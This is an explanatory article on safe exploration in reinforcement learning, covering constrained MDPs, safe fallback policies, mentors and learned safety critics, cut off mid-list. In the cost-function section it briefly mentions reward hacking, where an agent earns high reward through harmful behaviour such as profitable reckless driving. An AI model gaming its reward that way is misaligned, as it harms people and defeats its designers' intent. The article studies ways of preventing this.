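# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: combining uncertainty-driven exploration with learned cost functions

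## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the harm from those trials within acceptable limits while the agent learns. This matters a great deal for a robot that works near people or a controller that runs part of a power grid, because its mistakes can do real damage, unlike a crash in a simulator. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, expected more training to move into the real world, because things like people's reactions to a machine are hard to simulate.

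### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the agent senses what it can of its environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward, which is higher for results the designers want. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, and the return is the total reward over an episode. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

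For example, the state of a cart that carries goods across a warehouse is its position, speed and load. Its actions are steering, accelerating and braking. Its reward depends on how quickly it delivers, and each trip is one episode.

The cart receives a reward for the route it took, but it isn't told which route is best or how the others would have turned out. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that if an agent always repeats whatever has looked best so far, it may never try a better option whose current estimate happens to be low. So the agent has to explore by sometimes taking an action that looks worse on present evidence, in order to learn from the result.

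The simplest way to explore is at random. Under a rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. This exploration is undirected and, according to the same chapter, can take a very long time to reach the parts of the environment that matter. Directed exploration targets what the agent does not yet know. For example, the R-max algorithm treats every action the agent has not tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. More generally, a designer can add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states and actions where uncertainty is high.

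### How researchers came to pose the problem

Neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max accounts for danger. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced this problem to the assumption of ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Most exploration algorithms relied on this assumption, and their inventors had treated it as a harmless technicality. If it holds, the agent can eventually undo every mistake, so it may as well try everything. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot undo a crash.

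In an earlier workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel showed the effect on a simulated terrain where the agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. An R-max explorer went down into places it could not leave. An explorer that first checked whether it could get back mapped the whole region connected to its starting point.

Their 2012 definition of safety follows the same idea. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever an operator recalls the agent, it can return home with probability at least δ. The agent then collects as much reward and exploration bonus as it can within that limit. Later work has mostly kept the combination of a goal and a limit but changed what the limit measures. One reason is that reversibility is a poor stand-in for safety in many tasks. Ray and colleagues object that requiring it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

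The problem reached a wider audience when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues included it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, gave the example of a cleaning robot that may experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Concrete Problems* also warns about directed exploration, because an agent that coherently pursues a bad plan for a long time could do more harm than one that makes random mistakes.

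Engineers usually hard-code responses to known dangers. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. According to *Concrete Problems*, this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Nobody can list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid, so the agent needs some way to predict harm in situations its designers did not foresee.

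### Cost, budget and the constrained Markov decision process

To limit harm, one first has to measure it. The standard approach gives each step a second number besides the reward. This is the cost, which is zero for a harmless step and positive for a harmful one. For the cart, let a collision cost 1 and everything else cost 0. The safety budget, written $d$, is the largest expected total cost that the designers allow in an episode. States, actions, rewards, costs and a budget together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. For an episode of $T$ steps, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

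$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\big]\le d .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, which depend on the state and action at that step. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows $\pi$. Many papers also use discounting, which shrinks later rewards and costs by a constant factor per step, but the formula above and the cart example do not.

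Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward can still leave an agent with an incentive to behave unsafely. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and cost separate, so the designer can state the acceptable collision rate and leave the algorithm to find the trade-off. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this separation stops an agent from gaining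 high reward through harmful behavior, a form of reward hacking.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) also gives a mathematical reason, using an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first action counts. On the left it can stay, which scores 0 for both reward and safety, or move right, which scores +1 for reward and −1 for safety. On the right it can only stay, which scores +1 for both. The expected safety score must not fall below zero.

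Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves from there, its expected safety score is −0.6, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, it satisfies the constraint but earns a reward of only 0.2. The best permitted policy moves a quarter of the time and earns 0.4. Combining reward and safety into one score with a fixed weight on safety doesn't reliably produce this policy. The agent always moves if the weight is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At 1 all its choices tie, so no weight makes it prefer to move a quarter of the time.

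Separating cost from reward does not make either correct. Ray and colleagues report the objection that designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function, so constraints only move the difficulty elsewhere. They reply with the conjecture that a cost function should be easier to reuse. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

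### Staying within the budget while learning

Solving the CMDP gives the agent a good final policy but doesn't limit what it does while learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged and may break the constraint before then. With the adjustable collision fine, for example, the algorithm raises the fine when the car has too many collisions, so it needs collisions to find the right fine.

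Some guarantees hide violations by averaging over episodes. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies the main family of algorithms with such guarantees, which adjust a penalty as they learn. Every earlier bound on their errors let a violation in one episode cancel against extra caution in another. A cart with a budget of 0.10 could run at an expected cost of 0.18 in one episode and 0.02 in the next, and no violation would register because the average is 0.10. The paper proves the first bound for this family without such cancellation. Under that bound, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, but early episodes can still exceed the budget.

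Safe exploration sets a stricter requirement. The expected cost of $\pi_n$, the policy that the agent runs in episode $n$, must be at most $d$ in every episode, including the first. Wendl and colleagues write that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must not be unsafe. This requirement is hard to meet because the agent does not yet know how its environment works. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge, which is why these methods are given a safe policy to start from.

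### Average cost and the single bad run

The budget limits only the average cost. A cart that has a collision of cost 1 on one trip in ten has an expected cost of 0.10 per trip, and so does a cart that has one accident of cost 100 in every thousand trips. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the standard formulation because it lets a policy offset rare catastrophes against a large number of safe runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can also meet its budget within a single trip and still take isolated unsafe actions.

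Stricter limits exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, and the table lists three that show the range. In the table, $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $\xi$ is a probability the designer chooses.

| Limit | Formula | A cart that collides once on one trip in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | Allowed when $d=0.10$ |
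| Chance of any unsafe state | $P(\text{any unsafe state})\le\xi$ | Allowed only if $\xi$ is at least 0.10 |
| Every run | $P(C\le d)=1$ | Forbidden when $d=0.10$ |

A limit on expected cost gives some control over single runs. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them, so a budget of 0.10 keeps the chance of an unsafe run at 10% or less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this inequality to choose costs that turn a cumulative limit into a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe. Limiting the expected count can be too cautious, however. A policy with a 5% chance of spending four steps in an unsafe state has an expected count of 0.20, so a budget of 0.10 rejects it even though its chance of an unsafe run is below 10%.

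Wendl and colleagues limit expected cost, as do Vignola and colleagues, who leave limits on individual states to future work. A method that is "safe" in this sense keeps the average cost within the budget, but individual runs can still exceed it. Whether that is safe enough depends on how bad the worst run can be.

### Not knowing, and chance

The agent can be unsure about an action because the outcome is partly random or because it lacks data. Suppose people step into the shortcut at unpredictable moments, and the cart hits something on one trip in twenty. No amount of data will let the cart predict which trip will go wrong. At the start, the cart also does not know whether the rate is one in twenty or three in twenty. This second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks with experience. Vignola and colleagues include both kinds in their model of the environment: the next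 state is an unknown function of the present state and action, which can be learned from data, plus random noise that data cannot remove.

Only epistemic uncertainty is worth exploring, because it is the only kind that trials can reduce. Epistemic uncertainty also matters for safety. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a case with two candidate models of the environment, each with probability one half. A certain policy is unsafe under that belief but looks safe to a planner that averages the two models into one. Vignola and colleagues found the same fault in simulated control tasks, where an agent that used only its average model to check its budget exceeded that budget. A careful agent has to consider the whole range of models that fit its data.

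If the cart could learn about a risk only by taking it, it might have to take that risk many times to learn how large it is. One trip without a collision hardly distinguishes a collision rate of one in twenty from a rate of three in twenty. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore stress that the agent must be able to learn about states before it visits them, from similar states nearby. For example, a cart that has skidded slightly on one wet floor should expect to skid on other wet floors.

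### Two modes and a cart

*Concrete Problems* describes an early version of a solution, called trusted policy oversight, in which the agent may explore as long as a policy that people trust could still recover. For example, a helicopter may dive towards the ground if it can pull out in time. The methods that follow develop this idea by switching between two policies. The exploring policy seeks out states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is high. The safe policy is already known to keep expected cost within the budget, but usually earns less reward. The agent explores while a learned estimate of future cost is acceptable, and switches to the safe policy when it is not.

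The warehouse cart can now have numbers. Its budget is 0.10 per trip, and it has two routes.

| | Long route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 6 | 5 |
| True return | 6 | 10 |
| Predicted cost | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, σ | 0 | 0.10 |

The cart has little uncertainty about the long route, and driving it is the safe policy. It has never tried the shortcut, and its estimate of the return there is much too low. If it goes by estimated return alone, it will always take the long route, which it estimates at 6 against 5 for the shortcut. An exploration bonus could make it choose the shortcut, since that is the only route it has anything to learn about. The shortcut's predicted cost of 0.05 also fits the budget. But the uncertainty is twice as large as the prediction, and if the true cost is 0.15, trying the shortcut breaks the budget. If the true cost is within the budget,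 every trip by the long route gives up a return of 4. Regret is the total of such losses during learning.

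## The known safe policy and where it comes from

The warehouse cart has to make its first trip before it has any data. Suppose that one of its two routes always ends in a collision of cost 1 and the other never does, with nothing to indicate which is which. If the cart takes route A with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ if A is the bad route and $1-p$ if B is. At least one of these values is 0.5 or more, which is at least five times the budget of 0.10. A better algorithm cannot help, because no data can distinguish the two cases until the cart has driven somewhere. Staying in the depot would solve the problem only if staying there was already known to be harmless.

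This is why the methods here start from a safe policy. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier work for largely neglecting how to obtain such a policy and what makes it effective.

### What the safe policy has to guarantee

Let $V(s)$ be the expected total cost of following the safe policy from state $s$ to the end of the episode. The weaker guarantee is that the average of $V$ over the starting states is at most $d$. This is enough if the agent follows the safe policy from the beginning.

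An agent with two modes needs more. The cart's long route has an expected cost of 0.02 from the depot. Now suppose the exploring policy has driven the cart halfway down the shortcut at full speed before the safe policy takes over. The cart has to brake, turn round among people and drive back, and the figure of 0.02 does not cover that manoeuvre. At any step $t$ where the safe policy may have to take over, the cart needs

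$$c_1+\dots+c_{t-1}+V(s_t)\le d .$$

If nothing has gone wrong so far and turning back has an expected cost of 0.08, the cart can still return within its budget. If the expected cost is 0.30, it should have handed over control earlier.

Few tasks have a safe policy that meets this condition in every state, and Wendl and colleagues require less in their method, SOOPER. They assume that the safe policy stays within the budget from the starting states under every model of the environment consistent with prior knowledge. They also assume that its future cost from any state is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. Before each exploratory action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate (one raised to allow for uncertainty) of the cost still to come if the safe policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over at once.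 In the proof, it keeps control until the episode ends, so a manoeuvre that keeps the cart safe for only a few seconds is not enough.

### A hand-written brake

The simplest safe policy is an instruction to brake and stay put. It needs no training, and an engineer can check it by reading it. But it works only if stopping is harmless wherever the agent may need to stop. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a fast cart keeps moving for some distance after it brakes. Even an agent that can stop instantly may stop somewhere unsafe. In the navigation tasks of Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated test environments, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a hazard zone, so if it brakes there, the cost grows until the episode ends. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method, MASE, for assuming an emergency stop that works in any state.

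Braking also doesn't help the agent learn its task. To see how much this matters, Wendl and colleagues took a policy trained to reach a goal of radius 0.3 in Safety Gym and then shrank the radius to 0.15, which makes the goal harder to find. SOOPER used the old policy both as the safe policy and as the starting point for the exploring policy. SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) started its exploring policy from the same old policy but used a hand-written brake as its safe policy. It stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. In two further runs, one with each kind of safe policy, the exploring policy started from scratch and did not learn the task in the 200 episodes allowed.

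SOOPER and SAILR differ in more than their safe policies, so the safe policies may not account for the whole gap between them. The runs from scratch are more informative, because they show that a task-trained safe policy was not enough when the exploring policy had to learn everything itself. Starting the exploring policy from one that could already reach a larger goal helped most.

### A policy trained in simulation

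In a simulator, the agent can crash as often as it needs to, but simulated physics never quite matches real physics. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators with different friction, motor strength and other properties, in the hope that the real system resembles some of them.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives a small example in which training in simulation produces an unsafe policy even though every simulator is nearly right. The agent chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost at every later step. With one choice of numbers, action 1 leads to that state with probability 0.55 in every simulator and action 2 with probability 0.50, but the real probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. The budget allows a probability of at most 0.55. Training in simulation picks action 1, which earns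 more and just fits the budget there. In the real environment, action 1 exceeds the budget and only action 2 is safe.

SPiDR, their method, raises the cost wherever the simulators disagree. For each step of training, the program tries the same action in several simulators with different physics and measures how widely the next states spread. It then trains the policy on the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

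where $v$ is the sum of the variances of the next state's components and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The penalty accounts for the simulator's errors in predicting cost. If the simulated next state is a distance $D$ from the real one, and future cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the simulator misjudges future cost by at most $L\times D$ at that step. The sum of these bounds over an episode limits the gap between simulated and real cost. A proof by As and colleagues shows that if the penalty is large enough to cover the error for every state and action, any policy that meets the budget in simulation with the penalty included also meets it in reality.

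Calculating the true error requires real data, so $v$ is used in its place. As and colleagues bound the error in terms of $v$ with high probability, but only by assuming that the real physics is close to the average of the simulators. This assumption is crucial because an error shared by all the simulators does not make their predictions differ. In the example above, they all give the same probabilities. $v$ is not zero, because the next states still vary by chance, but it contains no information about the error.

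As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real machines, a small race car and a four-legged robot. They trained each policy only in simulation, then ran five real trials with the car and ten with the robot. SPiDR kept the cost within the budget on both machines, while plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the less cautious policy often overshot its target. These are few trials for judging rare accidents, since a car with a 10% chance of crashing on each run would still complete five runs without a crash 59% of the time.

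If the penalty is too large, the policy avoids places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. In the worst case, no policy stays within the budget, and the designers have to improve the simulator or learn on the real system.

SPiDR's theorem gives the weaker guarantee, which covers expected cost from the starting states. SOOPER can build on that guarantee, and Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the safe policies for their experiments on moving from one simulator to another. They also tested how much SOOPER depends on how cautious the safe policy is. In a more crowded version of the Safety Gym task, they trained three safe policies to cope with different gaps between the training physics and the real physics. The three policies earned different rewards at the start, but SOOPER stayed within the budget and reached the best achievable performance with each of them. A very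 cautious safe policy therefore did not lower the final reward, at least in this task.

In another test, Wendl and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.25 to every action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The safe policies had been trained without this noise. SOOPER still met the budget in all five tasks and lost no performance, which Wendl and colleagues attribute to the caution of the safe policies. In both tests, however, the safe policy met the budget, so the results don't show what would happen if it didn't. SOOPER's proof doesn't cover that case either.

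### A guide that never sees the task reward

A safe policy trained for one task may be of little use for the next. Yang and colleagues therefore train a policy they call the guide without any task reward, so that it can serve many tasks. They train it in a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. The guide must keep its expected cost within a budget. In place of the task reward, it receives one bonus for the distance each step covers and another for varying its actions.

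The distance bonus is a crude substitute for a novelty reward, since a robot could collect it by driving in circles. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly promote exploration, but found that it works in practice. A guide trained only to vary its actions was also safe, but it stayed within a smaller area, and exploring policies that learned with its help needed more interactions to perform well. As in the SOOPER experiment with the smaller goal, a safe policy was more useful when it also led the agent to places where it could learn more.

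Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in training is also safe in the real task under three strict conditions. The available actions must be the same, and the real budget must be at least as large as the training budget. Any two real situations that look the same to the guide must also have the same expected future cost, whatever the agent does next. For instance, the guide can ignore the goal's position if that position has no effect on danger.

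This result assumes there is no mismatch between the simulator and the real environment, which is the mismatch SPiDR tries to measure. If the real warehouse floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the third condition fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may provide no useful safety information if the cost function changes or the agent follows different paths. In one version of the method, the guide also takes over only after the first cost of an episode, when the agent is already in trouble, but the guide's training limits expected cost only from the usual starting states.

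### Policies trained on recorded data

Designers who lack a good simulator can train a safe policy on records of past operation. Wendl and colleagues trained one on two million recorded steps from a Safety Gym task. They used MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, and added a limit on cost. MOPO learns a model of the environment from the data and lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain, which keeps the policy close to situations that the data covers. The resulting policy stayed within that limit and still earned a useful reward.

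On a real race car, Wendl and colleagues needed far less data. They recorded 25,000 steps, about ten minutes of driving, and trained a safe policy on them, penalizing both reward and cost for uncertainty. SOOPER then improved on that policy without exceeding the budget. A policy trained in simulation drove the car during the recording, so this approach still needed an earlier source of safe behavior.

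Records of careful driving also contain few examples of danger. A policy trained on them can cope by staying in states the records cover, as long as it controls the whole episode. But if an exploring policy has already taken the cart somewhere unfamiliar, the safe policy may have no data on how to get back.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) deal with this by deliberately recording dangerous behaviour. In the navigation tasks, they place the robot at random positions and steer it towards the nearest obstacle. For an obstacle-avoidance task on a surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. They use the data to train a safety critic, which here estimates the probability of a future violation after each action, with more distant violations counting for less. A second policy, the recovery policy, learns to choose actions that minimise this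 estimate. The critic and the recovery policy both continue to learn once the robot starts its task.

Recovery RL therefore moves some violations to an earlier stage instead of preventing them. People can supervise that stage and limit the damage. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling its neighbors, performance was much worse without this stage. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good results, but performance dropped sharply with fewer.

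The recovery policy is trained in the kind of state where it has to take over, which may not be true of the other trained policies. But nobody knows in advance that it is safe, and it often wasn't. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many of the violations during learning happened while the recovery policy was already active. The results below are for two versions of the method, one that trains the recovery policy directly on the critic's estimates and one that plans ahead with a learned model of the environment.

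| Task | Direct version | Planning version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Obstacle avoidance on the surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the first two tasks, the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Some of these warnings may have come too late for any policy to help, and the count does not separate late warnings from failures of the recovery policy. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging because, where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the same warning could trigger a call to a human supervisor.

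### Asking a mentor

A human mentor can judge situations that nobody has simulated or recorded. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that an agent in a high-stakes setting should have a designated supervisor it can ask. They define catastrophe as irreparable harm and, like Moldovan and Abbeel, object that standard methods assume that no harm is irreparable.

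The agent then has to know when to ask. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a set of models of the world that are plausible given its experience, and judges each policy by the reward it would earn under the worst of them. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. If an event has never happened before, no data rules out a model in which it ends all future reward, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing it. This works even if the designers never thought of the event.

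Pessimism on its own would also stop the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can hand any decision to a mentor and learn from what happens. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about which models the agent considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing an unprecedented event of the kind its designers worry about. They also prove that its performance comes to at least match the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. However, the agent is idealized, and reasoning over so many models takes far more computing power than any real system has.

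Plaut, Zhu and Russell study a simpler problem. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99% safe in each round therefore has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 rounds.

Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the right action can change in arbitrary ways from one situation to the next, the agent cannot use past answers to decide what to do now. The second theorem shows that an algorithm's rate of asking and its shortfall compared with the mentor can both approach zero if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods and lessons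 from one situation apply to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends this result to environments where the agent's actions can permanently change what happens later. There too, the number of questions and the total shortfall both grow more slowly than the time the agent runs.

The usual objection to mentors is that they are expensive and make mistakes. The theorems largely address the expense, because they show that the agent asks for help less often as it learns. This depends on situations resembling earlier ones, and an agent that keeps meeting new kinds of situation will have to keep asking. The theorems offer less protection against the mentor's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's mentor can be any known safe policy that the designers want to improve, so it need not be the best at the task. But the guarantees are relative to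 the mentor, so if the mentor would drive into a crowded aisle, an agent that learns from it may do the same.

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. A real cart heading towards a person at full speed cannot wait for a reply, so it would still need a brake or another automatic safe policy until the mentor responds.

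## Learning to predict cost

To avoid a collision, the cart has to predict it early enough to brake. Researchers use the term "learned cost function" for several kinds of prediction, which need different data.

| What the agent learns | Question it answers for the cart | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | Is this step itself a collision? | Single steps with a measured cost |
| Safety critic | If the cart does this now and then follows a stated policy, how likely is a collision later? | Sequences of steps, some of them ending in violations |
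| Cost inferred from people | Would a person consider this step unsafe? | Labels or demonstrations |

Immediate cost is often easy to predict. For example, a bump sensor detects a collision as soon as it happens, so a designer can write a rule that assigns a cost to each detected collision. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes in its theory that the agent knows the immediate cost of every state and action but not how its actions change the state. If nobody can write the rule, a neural network can learn to predict the cost from steps where it was measured.

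The sensor reads zero until the cart hits something, so immediate cost alone gives no warning of a collision. One solution, used by ActSafe, is to learn a model of how the environment changes, simulate a path and add up the costs along it. A safety critic estimates future cost directly from experience, without simulation.

### How a safety critic learns

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained an early safety critic, and Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same method in Recovery RL. In both, an episode ends at the first violation. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ is a violation and 0 if it is not. The critic $Q$ estimates the discounted probability of a violation from that step on:

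$$Q(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the current state is a violation, $Q$ is 1. Otherwise, $Q$ is the expected risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the possible next states and the actions the policy $\pi$ takes there.

Suppose the shortcut ends with three cells in a row. The cart drives through them in order, and after the third it has a 10% chance of a collision. With $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives these values, starting from the last cell:

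- Cell 3: 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09
- Cell 2: 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081
- Cell 1: 0.9 × 0.081 = 0.0729

With a warning threshold of 0.08, the cart gets no warning in cell 1 and a warning in cell 2, one cell before where the collision can happen. This leaves the safe policy some room to act. A model of immediate cost would predict zero in all three cells.

The critic has to learn these values from recorded steps. For each one, the training program computes a target from the formula, using the critic's own estimate for the next step, and then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

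$$\tfrac12\Big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\big(c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2 .$$

$\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment to the critic. If all the estimates start at zero, a collision first raises the estimate for cell 3. The estimate for cell 2 rises only when the program next trains on a step from cell 2 to cell 3, and the estimate for cell 1 rises after that. Errors spread backwards in the same way, because an error in the estimate for cell 3 becomes part of the target for cell 2.

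The discount makes the estimate depend on how close the danger is. The true probability of a collision is 0.10 from every cell, and with $\gamma=1$ the critic would predict 0.10 in all three. With $\gamma=0.9$, its prediction twenty steps before the possible collision is only 0.012. A threshold of 0.08 therefore controls how early the warning comes, but does not keep the chance of a collision below 8%. Designers have to tune the threshold together with $\gamma$.

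When costs vary in size and the episode continues after a violation, the factor $(1-c_t)$ drops out and the critic estimates total future cost. In *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, Fan and Li (2019) trained such a critic, which they called a guard network. Before training on complex tasks, they gave it the safe steps from a single recorded run to keep it from settling too quickly on a wrong estimate.

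A critic's predictions also depend on what the agent does next. If the cart will brake in cell 2, entering cell 1 is harmless, but a critic trained on records of reckless driving still predicts a risk of 0.0729 there. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from early, unsafe policies can make a critic too pessimistic in this way. They train their critic on data from a policy that avoids actions the critic rates as too risky. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise use data from their task and recovery policies acting together.

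*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) replaces the recursion with a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish steps in runs that ended in a violation from steps drawn from all runs. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it does not need examples of steps that never lead to danger, which are hard to identify with certainty. If its output is $F$, the probability of a later violation is $F/(1-F)$. In each of the three cells, one run in ten ends in a collision, so $F$ is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and the formula returns 0.10. Because this value is the same for every cell, it does not show how close the danger is. The paper's analysis assumes that the predicted risk rises steadily on the way to an unsafe state, which is not true here.

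### Where the examples of danger come from

A critic can't learn to predict violations from data that contains none. The cart collides on average once in every ten drives through the three cells, and until the first collision an untrained critic's estimate can stay at zero. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, conclude that an agent whose only information about danger is a signal at the moment of failure has to fail a few times. To reduce failures during the real task, researchers have to get examples of violations from somewhere else.

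One source of training data is violations recorded deliberately, as in Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 recorded steps for the block-lifting task. They found that skipping training on these steps did far more harm than stopping all further learning once the task began, so the agent got most of what it needed to know about danger from the recordings.

The agent can also make its early mistakes under supervision. The practical version of ActSafe begins with a supervised warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which unsafe behavior is not penalized. The warm-up provides less than 5% of the method's data, but would take more than five hours on a robot that takes ten steps per second. Leaving the warm-up out of a count of violations makes the method look safer than it is.

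A third source is a setting where failure does little damage. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot or a robot with a person standing by. They first train the critic on an easier task in such a setting, then use it to restrict the agent on a new task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling, their agents had substantially fewer accidents on the new tasks than agents trained by standard methods.

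*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent that first trains a safety policy and its critics, starting with 5,000 random steps, and then loads them before it explores. The exploring policy starts from scratch, so at first the safety policy has to correct it most of the time. As with a safe policy trained in simulation, this works only if the same things are dangerous where the safety policy is trained and where the agent explores.

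### Asking people what counts as harm

Some harm is hard to measure. A bump sensor does not register that the cart has passed too close to someone. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking. The paper's method, RLSF, learns the immediate cost from people's judgments.

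A person watches a run and marks each short segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and safe otherwise. RLSF copies each segment's label to every state-action pair in it and trains a classifier on the labeled pairs. RLSF then assigns a cost of 1 to pairs that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and a cost of 0 to the rest.

Suppose a harmless spot just before a crossing occurs in six unsafe segments and four safe ones. RLSF then mistakenly gives it a cost of 1. If the person labels everything correctly, RLSF cannot give an unsafe state a cost of 0, because a truly unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues prove that, if the labels cover every state and action, a policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. With shorter segments, RLSF marks fewer safe states as unsafe, but people have to label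 more segments.

To save people work, RLSF shows them a run only if it contains enough states they have not yet judged. In simulated robot and driving tasks, it performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true cost function. Chirra and colleagues also reused a learned cost function to train a robot with a different body, without asking for more labels. But people judge runs that have already happened, so RLSF does not prevent the first harmful ones.

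Other methods infer the cost from demonstrations by careful experts. The demonstrations contain no violations, so the program has to work out what is dangerous from what the experts avoid. This can be ambiguous, since a driver may avoid an aisle because it is crowded or because it is longer. Chirra and colleagues add that demonstrations are not always available, for instance when a robot's body is very different from a person's.

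*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that learns which behavior is unsafe without needing real accidents. It first learns a model of the environment's dynamics and uses it to generate imagined runs. A person labels each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe, and ReQueST learns to predict reward from the labels, with a low reward for unsafe steps. The agent starts work only when the person is satisfied with these predictions.

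The program searches for four kinds of imagined run:

- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a label there is likely to change the predictions
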